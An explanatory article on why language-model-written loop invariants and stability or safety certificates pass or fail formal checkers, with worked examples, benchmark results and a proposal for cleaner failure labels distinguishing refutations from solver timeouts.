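# Why invariants and proof certificates written by language models succeed on some problems and fail on others

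## What invariants and certificates are, and how a model's proposal is checked

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof covers every possible run of the program, while a test covers only the runs somebody tried. Control engineers want the same kind of guarantee for machines whose state changes continuously, such as aircraft and robots. For example, they may want to prove that a machine settles after a disturbance or never enters a dangerous region. In both fields, the proof usually depends on one well-chosen mathematical object. For a program with a loop, this is a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. For a physical system, it is a function of the state, such as a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate. All of these are certificates, meaning objects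 whose properties, once checked, prove a claim about a system.

People have traditionally found certificates by hand or with specialised search programs. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked large language models to write them. A separate program, the checker, then accepts or rejects what the model writes. An instance is one program with a claim to prove, or one dynamical system with a property to certify. A proposal is the unchecked invariant or certificate that a model writes for an instance. Models now write acceptable proposals for a large share of published instances but fail on others that look very similar.

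### What a loop invariant has to satisfy

A program's text often does not determine how many times a loop will run, and the number may be in the billions, so checking each pass in turn is impractical. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare found a way around this in the late 1960s, and *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) gives the reasoning in its usual modern form. If a statement is true when the loop begins, and no single pass can turn it from true to false, then it is true after any number of passes. This is mathematical induction, and it replaces a proof about every pass with a proof about one arbitrary pass. A statement that meets both conditions is called inductive.

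An inductive statement must also help prove the claim. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, write the full requirement as a rule with three conditions. Let I be the invariant, P what holds before the loop, B the test that keeps the loop going, and Q the claim to prove.

- **Start:** P implies I.
- **Preservation:** if I and B both hold before a pass, then I holds after it.
- **Exit:** I, together with the failure of B, implies Q.

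The rule covers only loops that finish. Proving that a loop finishes requires a separate quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot decrease forever.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small program. A variable x starts at 3, and each pass of a loop adds 7. The loop stops after an arbitrary number of passes, and the claim is that x is not 700 at that point. We assume x is a mathematical integer, so it never overflows. The claim is true because x takes the values 3, 10, 17 and so on, going from 696 straight to 703. The task is to prove it without listing the values. In the table, "x mod 7" means the remainder when x is divided by 7.

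| Proposal | Holds at the start, x = 3? | Survives every pass? | Rules out 700? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x mod 7 = 0 | No | Yes | No |
| x > 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| x ≠ 700 | Yes | No: 693 leads to 700 | Yes |
| x mod 7 = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proposal "x mod 7 = 0" fails at the start, because x begins at 3, which leaves remainder 3. It uses the right quantity, since adding 7 never changes the remainder on division by 7, but gives it the wrong value. "x > 0" is a valid invariant, but it doesn't help prove this claim, because 700 is also positive.

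The proposal "x ≠ 700" misleads people because it fails the preservation condition even though the program never violates it. It implies the claim because it is the claim. But preservation must hold for every value that satisfies the proposal, including values the program never reaches. The number 693 is such a value, and one pass turns it into 700. The proposal "x mod 7 = 3" excludes 693 and passes all three tests, because the starting value 3 has remainder 3, a pass doesn't change the remainder, and 700 has remainder 0.

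### True, inductive and strong enough

The four proposals show how three easily confused properties differ. A proposal is true if it holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. It is inductive if it meets the start and preservation conditions, and strong enough if it meets the exit condition. Every inductive proposal is true, but some true proposals, such as "x ≠ 700", are not inductive. The proposal "x > 0" is true and inductive but not strong enough.

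*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to help verify processor designs, bases its method on this gap. A value such as 693 is a counterexample to induction, meaning a state that satisfies the statement but has a successor that violates it. *CIll* points out that when the statement is true, every such state is unreachable. So 693 is evidence that "x ≠ 700" needs an additional statement, such as "x mod 7 = 3", and not that the program has a bug. Looking back over more passes, a technique called k-induction, doesn't help in this case, because the chain 679, 686, 693 avoids 700 until the next step, and such a chain can be made any length.

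Their hardware example is similar. A circuit adds three numbers in two different orders, and the claim is that the two result registers always agree. The claim is not inductive on its own, because the results could agree now while the two pairs of partial sums that feed them have different totals, and the results would then disagree one clock tick later. The circuit never enters such a state, but proving this requires a helper statement that the two pairs of partial sums have equal totals.

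Researchers differ in which of these conditions they require for success. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, count a proposal as a success only if it meets all three. Wei and colleagues count an invariant as verified once a software verifier proves it true, a standard that "x > 0" would pass, and then measure separately whether it helps. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writing the proposals, 710 of 866 programs received a verified invariant. But under a 60-second limit, the model's help let the verifier finish only 21 programs that it could not finish alone, and under a 500-second limit, only one. Counting only these additional programs is a harsh measure, because their verifier, UAutomizer, finds its own invariants and needs no help on many of the programs.

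An earlier study, by Pei and colleagues in 2023, measured success in another way, by comparing the models' invariants with the output of Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from test runs. Wei and colleagues object that Daikon's invariants may themselves be false, and that a direct comparison can mark "a > 0" wrong where Daikon has "a ≥ 1", although the two are equivalent for integers. Success rates from these studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which property each study counted.

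### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A dynamical system has a state and a rule for how the state changes. Under the rule dx/dt = −x, for example, x moves toward 0 at a speed equal to its distance from 0. The point 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that a system that starts there stays there. An equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. We can show that 0 is stable by solving the equation. Most nonlinear systems have no formula for their solutions, but a Lyapunov function proves stability without one.

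*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) gives the standard definition of a Lyapunov function on a region as a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else in the region, and never increasing along the system's motion. Fu and colleagues describe V as a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium, whose level curves no trajectory crosses outward. By the chain rule, V's rate of change is its slope times the rate at which the state moves. For the system dx/dt = −x and V = x², the slope is 2x, so dV/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is never positive. V is also zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, so it is a Lyapunov function. In this example V strictly decreases everywhere except at 0, which also proves that the system converges to 0. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) includes this strict decrease in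 its definition.

A barrier certificate proves safety, meaning that no trajectory from a given set of initial states ever enters a given set of unsafe ones. Edwards and colleagues require a function B with B ≤ 0 on every initial state, B > 0 on every unsafe state, and dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0. Keep the rule dx/dt = −x, let the system start anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the states from 3 to 4 be unsafe. Then B = x² − 4 works. It is at most −3 on the initial states and at least 5 on the unsafe ones. It is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, where dB/dt = −8. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to pass through B = 0 on the way up, and at B = 0 the function is always falling. (Conventions vary: Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, reverse the signs, with B negative on the unsafe states.)

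The statement "B ≤ 0" is an invariant of the system, and the three requirements on B are the start, exit and preservation conditions in another notation. B can also fail in the same ways as the earlier invariants. If B is x² − 0.25 instead of x² − 4, the initial state x = 1 fails the start condition, as with "x mod 7 = 0". If B is x² − 25, the unsafe states fall inside the barrier, so B is too weak, as "x > 0" was. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) calls barrier certificates "functional analogs of inductive state invariants". A Lyapunov function V gives a nested set of invariants, "V ≤ c" for each positive level c inside the region, so a trajectory that starts close to the equilibrium stays close to it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) puts ranking functions, which prove that programs terminate, in the same family as these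 certificates.

A continuous trajectory must touch a boundary to cross it, so the third condition on B needs to hold only at the boundary. Loops differ in that they can jump over the boundary, as x does in the example program when it goes from 696 to 703 without touching 700. For discrete-time systems, Taheri and colleagues therefore require that B never increase from one step to the next, at any state.

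### From proposal to verdict

Each condition is a statement about infinitely many values, so testing cannot prove it. Checkers usually use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that tries to determine whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, but may not reach an answer. To prove a condition, the checker queries the solver for a violation. Cao and colleagues describe the general method for a condition of the form "whenever P holds, Q holds", which is to search for values at which P holds and Q does not.

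To check the preservation condition for "x ≠ 700", the solver looks for an x such that x ≠ 700 and x + 7 = 700. It finds x = 693 and returns "sat", for satisfiable. For "x mod 7 = 3", it looks for an x with remainder 3 such that x + 7 has a different remainder. No such integer exists, so it returns "unsat". The solver works on the formula instead of trying numbers one at a time, so this result covers every integer.

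An "unsat" answer proves the condition, while a "sat" answer refutes it and comes with a counterexample, concrete values for which the proposal breaks the condition. The solver may also time out, which leaves the proposal's correctness unknown. Cao and colleagues set the limit at 30 seconds per condition. dReal, a solver that can handle functions such as the cosine, can also answer "delta-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution, though the query itself may or may not have one. Cao and colleagues send conditions that end in a timeout or "delta-sat" to Lean, a proof assistant, where a language model tries to write a full proof and a small trusted program checks every step.

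Wei and colleagues use a software verifier to check whether the proposal is true of the program, and whether the claim holds if the proposal is assumed. If both answers are yes, the claim is proved. If the claim fails even under the assumption, it is false, because an assumption can only remove runs of the program. Every other combination is inconclusive, including those that end in a timeout.

The checker is part of a cycle of proposal and revision. In the system of Cao and colleagues, the model reads a formal description of the instance and writes a proposal. A screening step evaluates the proposal at sampled states and rejects it if it fails at any of them. Screening saves solver time, but passing it doesn't prove the proposal correct. A proposal that passes goes to the solvers or to Lean, and any counterexample or failed proof goes back to the model for another attempt. The cycle ends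 when the checker accepts a proposal, the model has made five, or 2,400 seconds have passed. Taheri and colleagues screen at 5,000 points and allow up to five rounds of up to four refinements each. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025) add an earlier step in which the model works through the preservation and exit conditions and revises its proposal before OpenJML, a verifier for Java, checks it.

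None of this requires trusting the model. Edwards and colleagues call a solver sound if it never answers "unsat" when a satisfying assignment exists. A sound checker never accepts a false proposal, whether the model guessed it, copied it or derived it by a faulty argument, so a bad proposal only wastes time.

The checker must be trusted, and so must the theorem that the conditions imply the property. Cao and colleagues proved those theorems in Lean, so a machine has checked both the theorems and the conditions. In practice, the claim may still not express what the engineer wanted, and some pipelines check only an approximation. The verifier of Taheri and colleagues sometimes replaces functions such as sine with Taylor polynomials to suit the solver, and the verdict then applies only to the polynomial system unless somebody also bounds the error. A sound checker accepts only correct proposals,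 but its failure to accept one does not show that the proposal is wrong unless it also finds a counterexample.

### Why no method finds every invariant

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly in finite time. Finding invariants is undecidable in general, and the difficulty appears even in programs that only add and subtract. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, gives the example of a program that takes a positive integer x. Its first loop computes y1 = x² by adding up x copies of x, and its second computes y2 = 2x² by adding up 2x copies. The program then asserts that y2 = 2·y1, which is always true, but no invariant made of linear equations and inequalities can prove it.

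This is because a linear formula, however long, describes finitely many convex regions, and a convex region that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them. The program has infinitely many even inputs, so two of them must land in the same region when the first loop ends. Suppose these are 2 and 4. The states are then x = 2 with y1 = 4 and four passes of the second loop remaining, and x = 4 with y1 = 16 and eight passes remaining. The halfway point is x = 3 with y1 = 10 and six passes remaining. The program never reaches that state, but the invariant must include it. From there the second loop produces y2 = 18, but the assertion requires 20. A formula that multiplies variables together would exclude the halfway point, but linear arithmetic doesn't allow such formulas.

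Shoham then runs an arbitrary counter machine, a minimal model of a computer, alongside this program. The combination has a linear invariant exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a linear invariant exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Monniaux's *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) proves a similar result for invariants that are a single convex region. In richer logics, even checking a proposed invariant is undecidable. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) establishes this for statements that combine "for all" with "there exists", so no checker can reach a verdict on every such proposal.

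Dynamical systems are no easier. Taheri and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Asarin and Maler that safety is undecidable even for systems whose speed is constant within each region of the state space. For stability, Fu and colleagues note that classical theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists but give no systematic way to write it down. As a counterpart to Shoham's program, they cite polynomial systems that are stable from every starting point but have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

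Undecidability rules out a method that never fails, but it does not determine which instances a given method will fail on, and the instances in most experiments are not the pathological ones. Akhond and colleagues drew 210 problems from a set in which earlier work had already found a valid invariant for every problem. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the same written instructions each time and collected 50 proposals per problem. For 103 problems, at least one proposal met all three conditions. For the other 107, all 50 failed. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of problems with at least one valid proposal to 78%. With 50 attempts per problem, bad luck is a poor explanation for most of the failures, so these results leave open why the same model succeeds on one instance and fails on another.

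## When the checker, and not the proposal, decides the outcome

A recorded failure can mean three things. The proposal may be wrong, meaning some run of the program contradicts it. It may be weak, meaning it is true but not enough to prove the claim. Or it may be unchecked, because the checker stopped before reaching a verdict. An unchecked proposal may be good, so it doesn't show that the model failed, but a study that reports a single success rate counts it with the wrong and weak ones. Among the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the *Quokka* experiments, timeouts outnumbered refuted proposals by almost nine to one.

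### Two queries and three verdicts

Because UAutomizer can work without help, Wei and colleagues could time it alone and then with a model's invariant. For each proposal, they run two queries in parallel. The truth query tests whether the proposal holds every time the program reaches the line the model chose, and the claim query tests whether the claim follows if the proposal is assumed. Each query returns "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and a timeout counts as inconclusive.

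A model saves time only when it splits the problem into two parts that are each easier than the whole. For the program that starts at 3 and keeps adding 7, proposing "x > 0" makes the truth query easy but leaves the claim query about as hard as the original problem, since UAutomizer still has to find the remainder. With "x ≠ 700", the claim query is immediate, but the truth query is the original problem. Only "x mod 7 = 3" makes both queries easy.

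This procedure cannot report that a proposed invariant is too weak. A solver that tests the exit condition directly can show that "x > 0" is too weak by returning x = 700 as a counterexample. In the claim query, however, UAutomizer may add its own invariants, so a weak proposal leads either to a proof that UAutomizer found mostly on its own or to a timeout.

The 866 instances are C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. They average 53 lines, compared with 22 to 27 in three earlier datasets. Wei and colleagues kept only instances that UAutomizer can decide on its own within 600 seconds, because measuring a speed-up requires a baseline time. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote one invariant per program.

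| Model | Verified invariants (of 866) | Programs at least 1.2 times faster | Programs at least 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 81 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 56 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 69 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 68 | 41 |
| o3 | 550 | 38 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 63 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 56 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 34 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 43 | 27 |

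A model that writes more verified invariants does not necessarily speed up more programs. OpenAI's o3 wrote 550 verified invariants and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote 342, yet Llama sped up more programs, partly because the measured time includes the model's writing time, which is about 8 seconds for o3 and 0.3 seconds for Llama.

The prompt also changed the number of verified invariants. GPT-5.2's total rose from 710 with no examples to 764 with two worked examples and 756 with four, and fell to 639 when the model was asked to reason step by step. The prompt without examples did best only on the number of programs that the verifier could finish within 60 seconds with help but not without, which was 21 with no examples and 20 with two or four. Wei and colleagues still conclude in their main text that a prompt without examples works best.

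Further training (fine-tuning) on UAutomizer's own invariants for 3,589 synthetic programs helped Qwen2.5-7B only a little, raising its verified invariants from 419 to 431. Sampling several proposals helped more. When GPT-5.2 wrote eight proposals for each program and only the fastest counted, the number of programs verified at least 1.2 times faster rose from 81 to 99. Using more than eight brought no further gain, because each proposal needs two simultaneous queries and the machine had 20 processor cores.

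The arrangement of the checks also matters. LEMUR, an earlier system, tests proposals one after another and asks the model for more whenever a check exceeds 30 seconds. With the same model and verifier, LEMUR made verification at least 1.2 times faster for 39 programs, compared with 81 for *Quokka*. The two systems also prompt the model differently, so the arrangement may not explain the whole gap.

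### What the timeouts contain

Wei and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by how the two queries ended.

| Outcome | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal refuted | 56 | 78 | 110 |
| Proposal proved, claim query timed out | 139 | 96 | 160 |
| Truth query timed out | 230 | 245 | 209 |
| Both queries timed out | 121 | 110 | 145 |
| All failures | 546 | 529 | 624 |

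Refuted proposals make up 10% of the failures for GPT-5.2, 15% for GPT-5.1 and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rest are various kinds of timeouts.

The counts in the failure table do not match the number of verified invariants. GPT-5.2 has verified invariants for 710 of 866 programs, which leaves 156 without one, but the failure table lists 407 (56 + 230 + 121). The other two models show the same mismatch. A stricter time limit in the failure table might explain it, since the table is meant to show why invariants fail to speed up verification. Until the reason is known, any rate that combines the two sets of figures would be unreliable, but the proportions within the failure table are still informative.

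Wei and colleagues infer from the timeouts that models don't understand what makes a query tractable for a solver. They also examined 50 timeouts by hand and found five recurring categories, and they give an example of two. In one, the proposal is correct and trivial to prove, but the verifier still doesn't finish. In the other, the proposal is correct but almost identical to the claim. The two examples show that a correct proposal can still time out, but not how often this happens.

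The two-query procedure may explain why near-copies of the claim time out. Proving a near-copy is almost the same problem as proving the claim, and the time limit for the truth query is only 1.2 times what UAutomizer originally needed. The query can therefore time out if the near-copy is slightly harder to prove, for example because it must hold on every pass through the loop, while the claim must hold only after the loop ends.

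Restating the claim isn't always a mistake. In the published example, x and y start at 0, and each pass of the loop adds 1 to y and then adds the new y to x. The claim is that y² − 2x + y = 0 after the loop. The model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the claim solved for x. Wei and colleagues describe this as a possible sign that the model cannot break a problem down. But if we ignore overflow, the proposal meets all three conditions on an invariant. It holds at the start, since both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the new x is y(y + 1)/2 + (y + 1) = (y + 1)(y + 2)/2, which is the same formula with y + 1 in place of y. And it implies the claim. A checker that tested the three conditions one by one could have accepted it.

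### A one-line proof that timed out

The checker's clearest failure is on one of the trivial invariants. The program reads a number k between 0 and 5, sets x, y and c to 0, and loops while c is less than k. Each pass adds 1 to c, adds 1 to y, and adds the fifth power of the new y to x. The claim is the formula for a sum of fifth powers, 12x = 2y⁶ + 6y⁵ + 5y⁴ − y². The model proposed the invariant "c == y", which takes one line to prove because both variables start at 0 and grow by 1 in every pass. UAutomizer did not finish in the time allowed, even though the program has only six possible runs, one for each value of k.

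A likely explanation is that the truth query gives UAutomizer the whole program, including the fifth powers. An SMT solver that received only the preservation condition would search for values with c = y and c + 1 ≠ y + 1 and immediately find that none exist.

Even without the timeout, the invariant "c == y" could not prove a claim about x, because it does not mention x. The result was recorded as a timeout, but an accurate description of the proposal is that it is true, inductive and weak.

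### Changing the verifier, or the way the invariant is written

A model's score depends on the checker as well as the model. When Wei and colleagues replaced the verifier UAutomizer with ESBMC, GPT-5.2's verified invariants fell from 710 to 455, a bigger drop than when they kept UAutomizer and replaced GPT-5.2 with o3. GPT-5.1's count fell from 694 to 399 with ESBMC. Because ESBMC has its own solving times, and therefore probably its own time limits, these figures don't measure its reasoning ability alone.

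The verifier can also affect which programs go into a dataset. Loopy, an earlier tool that uses a language model, decided 403 of the 469 programs in its developers' dataset within 600 seconds. UAutomizer, which uses no language model, decided 413. LEMUR's developers picked 47 programs for their dataset because UAutomizer could not decide them, and LEMUR decided 19. Wei and colleagues instead kept only programs that UAutomizer could decide. Both choices are defensible, but a model's success rate on such a dataset depends partly on the verifier used to filter it.

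Even the way an invariant is written can affect how fast the checker works. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which x starts at 0 and y at 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is no longer positive. The claim to be proved is that x ends up larger than y. UAutomizer's own invariant for this loop lists 21 separate ranges in 603 characters. The equation 5x + 3y = 300 also proves the claim, and it doubles the speed of verification.

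One study tested models on 123 hard instances, which each took UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. GPT-5.2's invariants were correct 72.4% of the time but sped up verification only 37.1% of the time. Training small models on UAutomizer's raw invariants helped only a little, much as in the *Quokka* experiments. In this study, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct invariants from 23.8% to 29.9%. The share reached 42.8% when another language model first shortened the training invariants and UAutomizer rechecked them.

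Pinto and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training data was the bottleneck. But they kept only invariants that UAutomizer had proved both true and sufficient, so their models may partly have learned to write invariants that UAutomizer can check easily.

### The same question, asked in a different order

A solver can also give different verdicts on two equivalent queries. SMT solvers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next, and an irrelevant change to the query can alter those choices. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small SMT solver for program verification, notes that renaming a variable can make a proof fail. Several techniques reduce this instability, but none removes it.

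In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured the effect on 60,000 variants of solver queries. They shuffled the order of the assertions in each query, which doesn't change its meaning, and ran the solvers Z3 and cvc5 for up to 20 minutes per variant. They count a query as unstable if the standard deviation of its running times is at least as large as their mean. If some variants time out, they count the query as unstable when the share that finishes is clearly between 5% and 95%.

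Between 0 and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Difficult queries were unstable more often, including 29% of the hard queries generated by ESBMC when run on Z3. Some queries took nearly 16 minutes in their original form but almost no time with the same assertions in a different order.

*A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one cause of solver instability to how solvers count depth. A solver that works with "for all" statements has to choose which particular cases to consider, and it usually limits how far it goes by giving each term a depth. That depth can depend on the order in which the solver happens to explore the branches of a proof. Correcting the count reduced this kind of instability by 94% on a set of queries known to be unstable.

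This is one possible explanation, unrelated to the model itself, for why a model might succeed on one instance and fail on a nearly identical one. None of these three studies used proposals from language models, so the size of the effect in invariant experiments is unknown. The effect matters most for experiments that rename variables to see whether a model relies on familiar names. Such an experiment should also check a known correct invariant on the renamed program, since the renaming may have affected the solver instead of the model.

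### The same certificates under different checkers

Research on dynamical systems best separates the checker's effect on the outcome from the proposal's. Cao and colleagues built DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 systems whose stability or safety must be certified. They collected 233 published entries and discarded 153 that were duplicates, close variants, needlessly padded or out of scope. They then added 11 extended versions and 14 new systems to the remaining 80, mostly to include more systems with five or more state variables.

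A strict check states every condition exactly, while some earlier tools leave out a small region around the equilibrium or accept "delta-sat" answers, which refer to a loosened query. Under their own rules, five such tools together certified 19 of the 51 systems they support. Under the exact conditions, they certified only 11. Four of the 8 lost certificates ended in "delta-sat", so the stricter check left them undecided rather than proving them false.

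The paper's own tool, LLM2Cert, certified 81 of the 105 systems with the model gpt-5.6-sol. It certified 57 when SMT solvers were the only checker and 60 when the proof assistant Lean was. With both checkers available, 63 systems needed only one proposal and no feedback. One proposal with both checkers therefore certified about as many systems as repeated attempts with one checker. Random variation between runs could account for the small difference.

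In one safety problem, no solver could verify a correct proposal. The system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and the model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 and zero on it. The function has to increase over time everywhere on the circle, so that no trajectory can leave. Its rate of change contains the cosine of x₁, which Z3 and another solver, Yices, do not support. The solver dReal supports cosines but needs limits on the variables, and this problem covers the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, reached its 30-second time limit.

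The proof is short by hand. With q = x₁²/5 − 7/5, the rate of change is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, neither square exceeds 1, so each of the first two terms is at least as large as the square in its numerator, and their sum is at least 1. Since |q| is at most 7/5 and |x₁x₂| is at most 1/2, the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 0.3. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at this proof, after one attempt with a wrong theorem name and one that misapplied the right theorem.

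LLM2Cert rejected the model's first response because the model had written "B =" before the formula, and the parser expected only the formula. Without a retry, the attempt would have counted as a failure even though the model had already solved the problem.

The totals of 57, 60 and 81 still reflect differences in both the proposals and the checking, because each checker returns different feedback, which leads to different proposals. Cao and colleagues therefore kept the 81 successful certificates and the 296 conditions they must meet fixed, and rechecked them with each checker on its own, allowing up to 900 seconds per condition.

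| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | All 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 59 |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Each condition sent to one or the other | 41 | 40 | 81 |

All 81 certificates are correct, so the shortfalls in the table, 22 for the SMT solvers and 17 for Lean, are correct certificates that the checker failed to confirm. A study that used only SMT solvers would have counted those 22 as the model's failures. More time made little difference to the solvers, which confirmed 58 certificates within 30 seconds per condition and only one more within 900. The kind of mathematics mattered more, since the solvers confirmed every certificate for a polynomial system and fewer than half of the others.

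Cao and colleagues selected these 81 certificates because the combined check had passed them, so the result of 81 out of 81 follows from the selection. For the same reason, 59 and 64 are not success rates for certificates in general. The set excludes correct certificates that neither checker could confirm, so the true share of overlooked certificates may be higher.

The Lean check can fail even when the certificate is valid, because a language model has to write the proof and may not succeed. Chance partly determines whether it does. Three of the conditions require a function to grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium, a requirement that LLM2Cert cannot express for its SMT solvers. Lean accepted proofs of all three in the original run, but one remained unproved in a separate set of Lean runs.

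### How the unresolved runs ended

LLM2Cert left 24 of the 105 systems unresolved. Cao and colleagues list the last recorded event in each run.

| Last event | Runs |
|---|---|
| Timeout of a Lean request, or end of the total time allowed | 10 |
| No readable proposal before the deadline | 6 |
| Lean proof in an invalid format | 3 |
| Timeout while Lean processed helper statements | 2 |
| Timeout of Lean's compiler | 1 |
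| Model provider's limit on requests | 1 |
| Model reported that it could not complete the proof | 1 |

None of these events is a refuted certificate. Three of the runs also contain a confirmed violation of another condition, so the model had certainly written a wrong proposal in those. The six runs without a readable proposal had nothing to check. We can't tell from the list whether the last certificate was right in the remaining runs, one of which ended because a server refused a request.

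The quality of feedback during the proof also changed the result. Cao and colleagues took 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed and restarted each from the same failed proof, with 900 seconds per condition. Given only the fact that the proof had failed, the model repaired 1 of the 26. With the compiler's raw messages, it repaired 17. With messages that gave the error's type and location, the part still to prove and any matching theorems from Lean's library, it repaired 21.

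The certificate and the statement to prove stayed the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the search for a proof. The 26 conditions come from systems in which the organised messages had already led to at least one repair. This selection favours the organised messages over the raw ones, but the jump from 1 to 17 is harder to explain that way.

### The labels a clean dataset would need

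If a study labels every timeout as "model failure", its explanation of those failures will partly describe the solver's limits. A classifier trained to predict failures from the text of each instance could do well by detecting terms that are hard for the solver, such as fifth powers or cosines, without learning whether the model was right. The time limit alone can change a label, and limits differ widely. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) gives each solver query 5 seconds, Cao and colleagues give each condition 30 seconds, and Wei and colleagues tie the limit to the verifier's original solving time.

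Competition organisers have long distinguished timeouts from refutations. *Benchmarking of Java Verification Tools at the Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP)* (2018) describes rules under which a run that reaches the time limit gets the answer "timeout" and counts as unknown.

Newer grading schemes for invariants again fail to separate faults in the invariant from limits of the checker. Pinto and colleagues give grade 0 to any invariant that UAutomizer has not proved true, grade 1 to one that is true but not proved sufficient, grade 2 to one that is sufficient but saves no time, and grade 3 to one that is sufficient and saves time. This works for choosing training data, since they keep only grades 2 and 3. The grades are too coarse to explain failures, because grade 0 includes both refuted and undecided invariants, and grade 1 includes both invariants that are too weak and those whose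 sufficiency check did not finish.

A dataset for explaining failures would need at least the following entries for each proposal.

| Entry | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Response | Readable, unreadable, or none in time |
| Claim of the instance | True, false or unknown |
| Truth of the proposal | Proved, refuted by an actual run, or undecided |
| Start, preservation and exit conditions, each separately | Proved, refuted with a counterexample, or undecided |
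| Relation to the claim | Copy, equivalent or different |
| Reason for each undecided check | Time, memory, "delta-sat", unsupported function or service error |
| Checker | Name, version, settings, time limit and time used |

These entries show that the familiar examples fail different conditions. The proposal "x ≠ 700" copies the claim and is true, but the checker refutes it on the preservation condition. The proposal "c == y" is also true and passes the start and preservation conditions, but it fails the exit condition because c = y = 1 with x = 0 satisfies the proposal and violates the formula.

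Undecided checks need further work before anyone draws conclusions from them. A second checker of a different kind would settle some, as Lean did for 21 of the 22 certificates that the SMT solvers had left open. Reordering the same query a few times would show whether the verdict is stable. Dropping the checks that remain undecided would bias the dataset towards instances that are easy for solvers. It is safer to report each result twice, once with all undecided proposals counted as correct and once with all counted as wrong.

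It also matters that the checker gives a separate verdict on each condition, because a revision can replace one kind of failure with another. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that when an invariant fails the preservation condition, the model sometimes weakens or deletes the invariant when it should strengthen it. The new version may pass preservation but fail the exit condition, and a single pass-or-fail label would show no change.

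## Which part of an invariant the model gets wrong

When a checker does refute a proposal or shows that it is too weak, the fault can lie in one small part. A loop from the problem set of Akhond and colleagues is a good example. In it, x starts at 0 and y at 1. Each pass adds 1 to x, then adds 1 to y if x is now below 50 and subtracts 1 from y otherwise. The loop runs while y is at least 0, and the claim is that x equals 100 when it stops. So y climbs to 50 and then falls to −1. This invariant proves the claim:

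(x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 49 and y = x + 1) or (x ≥ 50 and x + y = 99 and y ≥ −1)

The invariant has six clauses (statements that contain no "and" or "or"). The first three describe the climb and the last three describe the descent. If a model leaves out "y ≥ −1", the start and preservation conditions still hold, but the exit condition fails because x = 104 with y = −5 satisfies the remaining formula. If the model writes 98 instead of 99, preservation fails on the pass that takes x from 49 to 50. If it joins the two groups with "and" instead of "or", no state can satisfy the formula, so the start condition fails even though every clause is right.

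### Success on each condition

Akhond and colleagues tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-large, on one condition at a time. For each of 210 problems, they wrote one prompt per condition, included only what that condition mentions, and collected ten proposals per prompt. GPT-4o's success rate was 45% for the start condition, 40% for the exit condition and only 15% for preservation. All the problems have a known invariant, so the results do not extend to unsolved problems.

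The 15% is a poor measure of how hard preservation is within a full proof, even though these figures seem to show that preservation is the main difficulty. Each condition is trivial to meet on its own. The statement "true", which holds in every state, meets both the start and preservation conditions, and the claim itself meets the exit condition. A model that gave these answers could have scored 100% on all three. GPT-4o was prompted for an "extensive invariant", so it was probably attempting something close to a complete invariant each time.

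Akhond and colleagues then gave each model all of its partial answers, marked right or wrong, and asked it to combine them. GPT-4o had a correct answer for each of the three conditions on 26 problems, but it solved only 15 of these after 50 attempts to combine the answers. Mistral-large had 16 such problems and solved 9. Overall, splitting the task solved far fewer problems than asking for a whole invariant with written instructions, which solved 103.

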